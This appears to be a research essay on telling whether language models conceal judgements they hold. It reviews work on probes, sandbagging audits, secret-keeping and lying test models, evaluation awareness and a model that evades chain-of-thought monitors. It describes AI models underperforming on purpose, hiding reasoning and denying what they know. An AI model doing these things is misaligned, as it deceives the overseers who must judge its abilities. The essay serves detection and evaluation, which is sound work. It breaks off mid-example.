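Chat models usually refuse the requests that they represent as harmful, so a pattern of activity that accompanies refusal is easy to mistake for one that represents harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the two patterns at different places in the prompt. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed markers that end the user's turn. The paper compares activity at the last token of the request with activity at the last marker, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Refusal evidently depends on the markers, since removing them cut refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from at least 98% to between 81% and 85% in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

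For each layer, the researchers averaged the activity at the end of harmful requests to get one centre, m_harmful, and did the same for harmless requests to get another, m_harmless. The belief score of a new request is

Δ = average over layers of [cos(h, m_harmful) − cos(h, m_harmless)]

Here h is the activity at the end of the new request. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If h has a similarity of 0.70 with the harmful centre and 0.62 with the harmless one, that layer contributes 0.08. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful ones. A second score, calculated the same way from the activity at the last marker, measures whether that activity is more like refusing or accepting.

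The models' mistakes are the useful cases. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the models accepted were on average closer to the harmful centre, and harmless requests that they refused, such as how to kill the lights in a room, were closer to the harmless centre. At the last marker, the positions were reversed. So the models sometimes accepted requests that they represented as harmful and refused requests that they represented as harmless.

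The belief score separates individual requests less cleanly than it separates the averages. When Zhao and colleagues used the sign of the score to classify single requests, it identified 94% of the accepted harmful requests in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. It wrongly flagged only 22% of the refused harmless requests in Llama 3 and 8% in Qwen2, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and 1.5. These two models therefore seem to distinguish the requests, though not sharply, and zero may be the wrong dividing line, as the researchers acknowledge.

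The researchers also tested whether the models use this information. Adding either the harmfulness pattern or the refusal pattern to harmless requests made models refuse, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the patterns by refusals alone. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, models began to answer "Certainly" when the harmfulness pattern was added, but generally still answered "No" when the refusal pattern was added. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness pattern produced "No", while subtracting the refusal pattern did not.

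This is good evidence for two separate representations, but subtracting the refusal pattern from harmless requests tended to make the model answer "Certainly" to a plain question about harm. If the pattern carries no judgement of harm, subtracting it must have changed the model's choice of word. An evaluator who asks such a question may partly be measuring the model's tendency to say no.

Training can also change behaviour without much changing this representation. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests, the models also accepted harmful requests outside those examples, but their belief scores hardly changed. By contrast, some harmful requests reworded to be persuasive had negative belief scores, so the rewording may have changed the model's assessment as well as its behaviour.

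A request can be harmless even when the plan it concerns is harmful, as when someone asks a model to check the chlorine plan. An evaluator would therefore have to compute new centres from dangerous and harmless plans, and couldn't assume that these would separate as well as the centres for requests.

### Answers that a model can rank but doesn't give

Models also fail to state ordinary facts that nobody trained them to avoid. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by ranking answers. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and defines K as the share of pairs in which a scoring function scores the correct answer higher. An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, whereas an internal one may also use its internal activity. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has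 a higher average K than every external function, by more than chance would explain.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It is a trick question because B58 is also a BMW engine. The scores below for six possible answers come from Gemma 2 9B's probabilities and from a probe.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
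|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By the probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. When the model is asked whether each answer is true, "Volvo" ranks above two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above three. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives its top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being right, so a perfect ranking doesn't mean that the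 probe would have classified any of the answers as correct.

Across three models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's average K was 40% higher than the best external function's. This gap is relative, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

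The comparison somewhat favours the probe. The definition covers every possible external function, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They also trained the probe on labelled questions and didn't train the external functions. A trained external function might have narrowed the gap, though some of the difference is probably real. The models had no reason to conceal facts such as who makes a bus, so hidden knowledge in this sense doesn't imply that a model is unwilling to state it.

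### When only the threshold is wrong

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed. It answered "Yes" to all of them, though the correct answer to half was "No". An evaluator who saw only these answers would have concluded that the model couldn't judge validity. But the researchers also calculated each answer's margin, which is how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" before it chose a word. Ranking the conclusions by margin separated valid from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, not far below the probe's 0.96. The model still always chose "Yes" because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

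The researchers then counted the answer as "Yes" only when the margin exceeded about 2.9. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model. Signal detection theory predicts 81% for the d′ of 1.72 they measured in the margins, since Φ(1.72/2) is 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the average margin to zero. In larger versions of the model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe beat the margin by only about 0.01.

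They conclude that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the answer probabilities, but is missed because the threshold is badly placed. For questions with two possible answers, this is a strong reason to check the probabilities before training a probe. A badly placed threshold can't explain the results from *Inside-Out*, though, because K compares answers to the same question, and a threshold that treats all the answers alike doesn't affect their order.

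Other studies suggest that the share varies. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) divides the gap between what a model answers and what a probe can decode into the part that a better rule for reading the answer probabilities would recover and the rest. On the same recordings, the recoverable part was 0.20 and the rest 0.06 for Qwen2-Audio, but 0.08 and 0.37 for Phi-4-MM. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), measures of a model's uncertainty taken from its token probabilities detected errors little better than chance. However, those measures record how unsure a model is about its next word, not how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No".

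A misplaced threshold isn't evidence of avoidance either. Qwen3-0.6B favoured "Yes" by 2.6 standard deviations before any post-training, so this bias didn't come from its developers teaching it to approve conclusions. To find out whether a high threshold for "bad" reflects avoidance, the evaluator can compare the margins on the water plans with those on the dairy plans. If both are shifted equally towards "fine", the model has a general bias towards that answer. A larger shift on the water plans would suggest that the model was trained to treat that topic differently.

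### When the answer misreads the evidence

Moving the threshold doesn't help when the answer probabilities rank the cases in the wrong order. Laubrock found many such cases in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. For each text, Laubrock recorded how strongly the model favoured "AI" over "human". He then calculated d′ from how this preference ranked the texts, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold.

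The probes did even better on the newspaper articles (a median d′ of 2.66) and the textbook summaries (3.70) than on the chat messages. The scores for the models' own preferences were mostly near zero and often negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper articles, which means that, given one human article and one AI article, it would favour "AI" more strongly for the human one about 76% of the time.

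Post-training lowered d′ on average. With the same prompt, d′ was lower in the post-trained model than in its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six pairs was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). When Laubrock added two other prompts, the mean change was −0.29, but d′ fell with all three prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. An evaluator therefore couldn't count on finding this effect in a given model.

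Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged negated statements, such as the true sentence "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In every base model, the probes reached a d′ of 4.54, the highest the test could measure.

| Model | Answers of the base model, d′ | Answers after post-training, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
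| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The two Gemma base models rarely favoured either of the answer words, so their figures are less reliable.)

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" to almost everything, so they also had badly placed thresholds. But even with a neutral threshold, OLMo 2's d′ of 0.80 would give an accuracy of only 66%, and Apertus's accuracy would fall to 33%, which is worse than answering "False" every time. Laubrock points out, against Villuri and colleagues, that no threshold can produce a d′ below zero. Villuri and colleagues had found a similar limit when they told a model with 4 billion parameters to answer with "A" and "B" instead of words. In one arrangement, the model's margins ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, and moving the threshold didn't correct the ranking.

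The perfect probe scores on negated statements don't establish that the model combined the fact with the negation. Every statement in that set contained a "not", so a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the city belongs to the country and learning from the labels to reverse the result. In one of Laubrock's tests, a probe trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones the wrong way round in the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, as one would expect if those models represented whether the city and country matched and ignored the "not". Training a single probe on plain and negated statements together would have been a better test.

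Laubrock also traced where post-training acts by copying activity between base models and versions that had been through the first stage of post-training. The Apertus base model judged the textbook summaries with a d′ of 0.43. Copying in the trained version's activity for the words of the summary, halfway up the network, didn't change this. Copying in the trained version's activity for the words after the summary, where the prompt asks who wrote it, lowered d′ to −0.42. By that depth, the two versions differed more in how they turned the text into an answer than in how they represented it. In OLMo 2, however, a large part of the improvement on negated statements first appeared in the representation of the statement itself.

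### Two thousand labels

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations to find out whether training data can set the direction of the error. Some versions also received about 2,000 judgements of whether German news articles were written by a person or an AI, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

| Texts judged | No authorship labels | Correct labels | Random labels |
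|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on articles and summaries but made them worse than chance on chat messages. Yet a probe separated human from AI chat messages about as well in the fine-tuned model as in the base model. Evidently, the features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chat, and the model applied to chat what it had learned from news. Laubrock checked this message by message with a probe trained on news in the base model. The probe's scores for the chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model fine-tuned on correct labels and at 0.04 with those of the model fine-tuned on random labels.

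In another version, the labels followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. This improved the answers on the textbook summaries, where AI texts were more formal. Control training on an unrelated judgement in the same format had little effect on answers about the three kinds of text Laubrock had collected, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the results.

The study doesn't show what caused the original fall of 0.34. The version trained on ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline in the official OLMo 2, which had trained on far more data. A search of the training data for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that post-training improves the kinds of judgement it includes examples of, but two sets of training data aren't enough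 to establish it.

The training study shows that a model can contain the information for a judgement and still answer worse than chance, without having any reason to hide anything. The same could happen with the chlorine plan. If post-training included thousands of reviews of business plans, and the plans with long, candid appendices were usually sound, the model might learn to treat candour as a sign of a sound plan. It would then rate a plan that discloses the cattle farm more favourably than one that doesn't mention it. A probe could still separate the dangerous plans from the harmless ones, and the model would then appear to the evaluator to be suppressing its judgement on behalf of a client.

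When the readout is faulty, the model has the information it needs for the judgement but may never have made it, so a failure to report the judgement need not reflect unwillingness. This can happen even with facts that the model states openly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked a Claude model questions that required choosing between two scientists, and separately asked it for the two facts that settled each choice. In 61% of the cases where the model chose wrongly, it had answered both factual questions correctly.

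Comparing the probe with the answer probabilities narrows down where the fault lies.

| Does the probe separate the plans? | Do the answer probabilities? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, but the answers are all "fine" | The threshold |
| Yes | Hardly | The information doesn't reach the answer |
| Yes | Yes, in the wrong direction | The answer relies on misleading cues or reverses good ones |
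| No | No | The model may not recognise the danger, or the probe missed it |

Villuri and colleagues call the second pattern concealment, but none of the patterns reveals a motive. Training that suppresses a conclusion could produce any of the first three. To tell suppression from an innocent fault, the evaluator has to check whether the error depends on the conditions around the question. A model that misreads appendices should misread them whoever is paying, and in plans for dairies as well as for water. If the error appears only when the plan belongs to a client, or disappears when the model judges the same answer presented as someone else's, reluctance is the better explanation.

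Giving a model labelled examples is a poor way to tell whether it can't judge outcomes or won't report its judgement. Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of Laubrock's 11 tests on chat messages, which suggests that the models had partly been relying on the wrong cues. But examples in context also reduced censorship in models that had learned to conceal facts, so an improvement is consistent with either explanation.

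### What written reasoning adds

Unlike a probe, a chain of thought can show both a model's judgement and its reason for leaving that judgement out of its answer. When it shows both, it is the most direct evidence of withholding. For example, a model might write that people will probably fall ill, that the client won't want to hear this, and that it will therefore stress the savings.

Most remarks are less explicit. A model that mentions the cattle farm in its working may only be listing what the plan contains, or considering an objection it then rejects. The evaluator can mark the working and the answers separately for many plans and their twins, and calculate d′ for each set of marks. If the model's working predicts illness for 80% of the dangerous plans and 5% of the harmless ones, the model recognises the danger, whatever answers it gives.

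The absence of a remark proves much less, because a model can make a judgement without writing it down, and some models can control what they write. This applies to the judge models whose reasoning never mentioned the consequences described in their prompts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

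The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. They show that Astra can keep a verdict out of its reasoning when told to, but not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card, as quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the chain of thought revealed misbehaviour to a lesser extent even in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and OpenAI also reports results for conditions in which it did nothing to encourage evasion.

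OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But many tests of recognition need little reasoning. The chlorine plan requires the model to connect two facts, which a strong model can probably do without writing anything. Recognising an intricate accounting fraud might take pages of written reasoning, so the chain of thought should remain more useful in such cases.

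Changes in model design could reduce what the written reasoning contains. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model can pass its activity through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it do more work without writing more. Several safety experts told Fortune they were mainly concerned that the precedent might lead other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

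OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Probes are an obvious candidate, but the probe studies of harmfulness, hidden knowledge, thresholds and authorship all used models with at most 12 billion parameters. They also required access to the models' weights. OpenAI hasn't released Astra's weights, so an outside evaluator can't check whether the same methods work on it.

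## Validating the method and reaching a verdict

Any of these methods can misclassify a model, and the only way to learn how often is to run the method on models whose true state is already known. The evaluator needs some models that recognise the danger and hide it, some that can't recognise it, and some that recognise it and report it. If every test model were hiding something, a method that classified every model as hiding something would get a perfect score.

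The evaluator should publish the misses and the false alarms together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports both for its method of detecting deliberate underperformance. At a threshold that flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, the method caught 10 of 11 runs in which a model held back on targeted items, but only 2 of 11 in which it held back uniformly. Few evaluators will have 171 models. If a method flags none of ten ordinary models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, because a method with that rate would flag none of the ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

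When few models hide their judgement, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of a method's positive results wrong. Suppose 10 models in 100 hide their judgement, and the method flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 8 models correctly and 9 wrongly.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of test model. The Taboo models give hints about a word (gold, moon or flag) that they have learned never to say. The Side Constraint model follows an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. The instruction is given in Base64, a simple encoding of text. The User Gender models answer every question as though the user were a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.

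A test model is useful only if it has the knowledge it hides, so the researchers gave each one a task that required the secret. They asked the Taboo models for hints about any word they chose, and asked the User Gender models two-option questions whose answers depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as untrained ones that had the secret in their prompt. Untrained models without the secret scored at or near chance.

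A small language model then tried to guess each secret using various methods. The best method started the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. Having that model write the user's next message also worked well. Both methods gave the guesser a success rate above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Neither worked well on the Taboo models, whose training had strongly suppressed one word.

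Reading internal activity helped less. A model can refuse to name its secret without using the secret, in which case its activity will contain little information about it. An evaluator studying the chlorine plan should therefore record activity both when the model declines to comment and when it does a task that requires the judgement, such as scheduling a boil-water notice.

The researchers took two precautions worth copying. They extracted the same internal information from the untrained models, and it didn't help the guesser, apart from a slight signal in the model that could already decode some Base64. They also mixed ten times as much ordinary chat into the training data for the Taboo and User Gender models. Without this step, in an earlier draft, the internal methods had looked unrealistically good on the Taboo models.

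Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, question whether such models believe the opposite of what they say, since a model might have learned to give a denial by reflex. They gave gender-secret models new tasks that drew on the user's gender without asking about it, such as a translation in which the verb must agree with the speaker's gender. The earlier female version assumed that the user was male 23% of the time. Across seven existing families of test models, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

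Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention the hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers, then tested four lie detectors on them. The table gives median scores for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
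| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A detector that works on models instructed to lie may fail on models trained to lie, but part of the failure comes from the threshold. The probe on the answer has an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies. That would give an accuracy of about 68% if the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width and the threshold sat midway between them. Its accuracy was 52% because the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of answers in ordinary chats. They also found a threshold error in the code for an earlier probe. Correcting it cut the share of lies that probe caught, at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate, from at least 96% to 73%.

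The fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score overstates its ability because the researchers had used the reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs, a circularity that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a collection of verified liars contains only lies that someone can already detect. A method's miss rate on such models probably understates its miss rate on lies that nobody has yet learned to detect.

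### Five models and a team that didn't know which was which

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Another team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be harmless.

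The first team made the underperformance verifiable by using password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless a particular cue appears in its input. If the score rises when the cue is present, the model has the ability. The second team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which training was allowed. The table shows how confident the second team was that each model was underperforming.

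| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A 70-billion-parameter model that imitated a much weaker one on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | The same base, underperforming only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switching languages in its reasoning | 91% | 49% |
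| Yew | The small harmless model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, they were right only about Oak and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After the second phase, they were right about Cedar and Maple but had changed their minds about Oak.

In the first phase, the team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, which they expected to help a model with hidden ability most. But prompts, even ones unrelated to the task, sometimes raised the harmless models' scores by as much or more. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a weaker model. Deception probes gave Cedar consistently high scores, but double negatives also raised other models' probe scores, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

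Yew is the most instructive case for an evaluator of the chlorine plan, because it really lacked the ability. It was a copy of the team's harmless comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to perform better and took Yew's ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that hadn't worked, as signs of concealment. Without a test model of this kind, an evaluator won't discover that they are making the same mistake.

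In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer from a stronger model. On the tasks they tried, this raised Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocks. The team later found that one demonstration would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points. The password raises it by only 13, so the size of an improvement doesn't measure how much a model was hiding.

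Harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Nearly every model could reach a perfect score on noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the demonstration. The team also kept whichever stage of training improved the test score most, which would make any model appear to gain something.

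The final score of two out of five understates how well the method works. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking challenges, and Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have corrected both verdicts. Baobab would still have been difficult. The study tested a single team on ten models, including those in an easier practice round, so it can't give reliable error rates.

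Training on a neighbouring topic does not always work. Training Cedar on one task released its ability on most others, but training Oak on other tasks did not release its ability on the hacking challenges. A demonstration about dairies may likewise fail to release a judgement that a model suppresses only for water. But if the evaluator trains the model on one dangerous water plan with the answer "bad", it may learn to answer "bad" whatever the plan. It would be better to train it on a dangerous plan and a matching harmless one, test it on new pairs, and give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. An improvement suggests hidden recognition only if it is much larger than that model's.

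Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible underperformance, whether or not anyone can detect it. This is good advice for someone who wants to know the most a model could do, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the original model was withholding a judgement, since the harmless models improved as well.

### Whether implanted concealment resembles the natural kind

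A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than a model that conceals something for its own reasons. The locked model's ability depends on one learned condition, while concealment that develops over long training might have many causes and be harder to remove. A model with a goal might also resist the evaluator's attempts to unlock it.

Implanted concealment can also be harder to find than concealment that arises without such training. Cedar learned to underperform directly through training, so it never had to reason about when to fail. A model without that training might have to work out in writing which questions to get wrong, and an evaluator could read that reasoning. In the practice round, one model trained on the outputs of a model instructed to underperform was easier to catch because it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. How researchers implant the behaviour therefore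 affects how good a detection method looks.

The ranking of methods also differs between the two kinds of test model, since having the model write the user's next message worked on implanted secrets but not on censored facts. An evaluator should use both kinds and report error rates separately for each.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a test that does not require a hidden ability. The model answers harmless data-analysis questions but is told that they measure whether it could falsify research, and that a high score will lead to training that removes this capability. A drop in the score suggests that the model is disposed to hold back when it believes such a warning. An evaluator could give a similar warning with the dairy plans, on which the model's ability is already established. A drop would show that the model holds back under threat, but not that it had done so on the water plans.

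### When the model recognises a test

A model may misreport even in a neutral condition, which is meant to give it no reason to, because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models tell tests from real use. Each model was given 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of people using models for chat or coding, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

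These figures depend partly on the transcripts. All the models rated conversations as more like real use when Claude had written them, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. The public transcripts may also not resemble any company's actual traffic.

Measuring awareness raises the same problem as measuring moral judgement. Li and colleagues treat a model's answers to direct questions as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. Counting spontaneous remarks in the chain of thought gives only a lower limit.

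A model's internal activity offers some independent evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, the best probe distinguished tests from other use with an AUC above 0.7. In the Olmo models, the distinction was present before post-training, and the early stages of post-training strengthened it.

Awareness of being tested can also change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites work suggesting that models may behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention evaluations.

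If a model is more candid when it recognises a test, the test still fairly measures its ability to judge outcomes but overstates its willingness to warn a real utility. If it is more guarded, the test understates both. Matched twins are easy to recognise as a test because real users seldom send two plans that differ in one sentence. The evaluator can put each twin in a separate conversation, place it among routine requests, and base the wording on real documents. They can then ask the model in a new conversation whether each transcript looks like a test, and check whether its verdicts on the plans differ between items that look real and items that look like tests.

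### Saying what the evaluator would believe

A model may answer well throughout training without having learned to report its own judgement, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about human values and human approval. If its raters never read appendices, the model could earn high marks either by reporting whether a plan is dangerous or by predicting whether the raters will think it is.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable model to report what it believes, even about matters its trainers can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced it in 2021. "Latent" refers to facts that the people asking can't observe directly.

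Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. Let Y be the fact in question, o the information the model has, and P the model's own probabilities. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

So an honest answer is the model's best guess, which may be wrong. The paper uses the term "evaluation simulator" for a model that always gives the evaluator's best guess, such as the model in the example that predicts the raters.

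The paper proves two results about training that rewards answers matching the evaluator's best guess. One is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn to predict them, every model that is fully capable at the training objective is an evaluation simulator. This nearly restates the reward, since when raters mark down a correct warning about an appendix, the model with the best score will omit it.

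The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then both get full marks in training. A training method that does not favour one fully capable model over another may therefore produce the simulator, so it cannot guarantee honesty.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. A "fully capable" model chooses the best possible answers according to the objective after any change in conditions. The model and its developers must divide the world into the same variables, and the model must not be mistaken about what it observes. Each question is about the value of one variable, and the model answers with a single value instead of a probability.

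Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. Real training methods also favour some models over others that would score equally well. They might favour honest models, because a simulator has to keep track of the raters' blind spots as well as the facts, or they might favour simulators, because raters often rely on simple cues. The theorem also doesn't cover training that uses the model's internal activity, an approach the researchers suggest for further work.

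An evaluator can also use cases that the original raters misjudged. The chlorine plan can expose a simulator because the evaluator knows what is in the appendix and can guess that a hurried rater would miss it. The test fails where the evaluator has the same blind spots as the raters, or where nobody knows the answer. A model that recognises the test might also pass by predicting what this more careful evaluator would say instead of what the raters would.

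### Choosing a verdict

If a model calls the dangerous plans bad and the harmless ones fine, on every topic and under pressure, the evaluator can say that the model recognises and reports these outcomes. The table covers models that don't do this consistently.

| Verdict | Results that support it | Main alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | The model separates the twins in forced choices, in ratings or when judging another model's answer, but needs more evidence to say "bad" on this topic or under pressure | A general preference for "No" or "fine" |
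| Suppressed | Rewording the question recovers little, but changing the context or weights produces verdicts that separate the twins, and the original gap is confined to one topic or setting | The method taught the judgement |
| Information present but unused | A probe separates the twins and passes its controls, but answers remain poor on permitted topics too, whatever the setting or elicitation method | Broad suppression that the methods didn't reach |
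| Probably unable | Answers, probes and elicitation all fail, the model lacks the necessary facts or also fails on permitted topics, and the same methods work on comparable test models with hidden ability | Concealment unlike that of the test models |
| Undetermined | The results conflict, a control fails, or there are too few items | |

A low d′ on the avoided topic is consistent with every row, since suppression alone can reduce d′ to zero. The third row is the readout failure, in which the model may never have made the judgement. The evaluator may also need separate verdicts on whether the model predicts the illness and whether it judges that the saving doesn't excuse the illness.

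### One evaluation from start to finish

This example and its numbers are invented. A regulator wants to know why a model keeps approving dangerous water plans. The evaluator first runs the whole procedure on 30 test models. The procedure returns "reluctant" or "suppressed" for 7 of the 10 models that hide their judgement of outcomes, 1 of the 10 that can't judge outcomes, and 1 of the 10 that judge outcomes and report the judgement. It therefore misses 3 of the 10 models that hide their judgement and gives false alarms for 2 of the other 20. The true detection rate could be between 35% and 93%, and the true false-alarm rate between 1% and 32%.

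The evaluator then tests the regulator's model on 200 pairs of dairy plans and 200 pairs of water plans.

| Test | Dairy | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans called bad | 180 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Harmless plans called bad | 8 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| d′ and c from these answers | 3.03 and 0.23 | 1.50 and 1.13 |
| Picks the dangerous plan in a forced choice | 194 of 200 | 134 of 200 |
| Rejects another model's "I see no problem" (dangerous / harmless) | 184 / 9 | 76 / 10 |
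| Calls the plan bad after 16 unrelated questions and answers (dangerous / harmless) | 182 / 9 | 150 / 10 |
| Calls the plan bad in text outside the chat format (dangerous / harmless) | 181 / 10 | 156 / 12 |
| AUC of a probe trained on other dairy plans | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The model judges dairy plans well, and it correctly answers 48 of 50 factual questions about bacteria in water, so it knows the microbiology. A comparison model that freely criticises utilities condemns 91% of the dangerous dairy plans and 85% of the dangerous water plans. The greater difficulty of the water plans therefore explains about 6 points of the first model's 55-point gap.

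If the model were only reluctant to condemn plans, the forced choice would remove that effect, and with the same sensitivity as on dairies it should score about 98%. It scores 67%, about what it would get by picking out the 35% of dangerous plans it already condemns and guessing on the rest. Attributing the answer to another model doesn't help much either.

Changing the context does improve the model's verdicts. After the 16 unrelated questions and answers, the model condemns 80 more dangerous water plans but only 4 more harmless ones, and d′ rises from 1.50 to 2.32. The same questions and answers raise the hit rate by at most 6 points in any of the ten test models that lack the ability. Text outside the chat format has a similar effect. The model condemns 138 of the same plans under both methods, compared with about 117 expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Neither method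 changes the weights or mentions water, so neither is likely to have taught the model to judge these plans.

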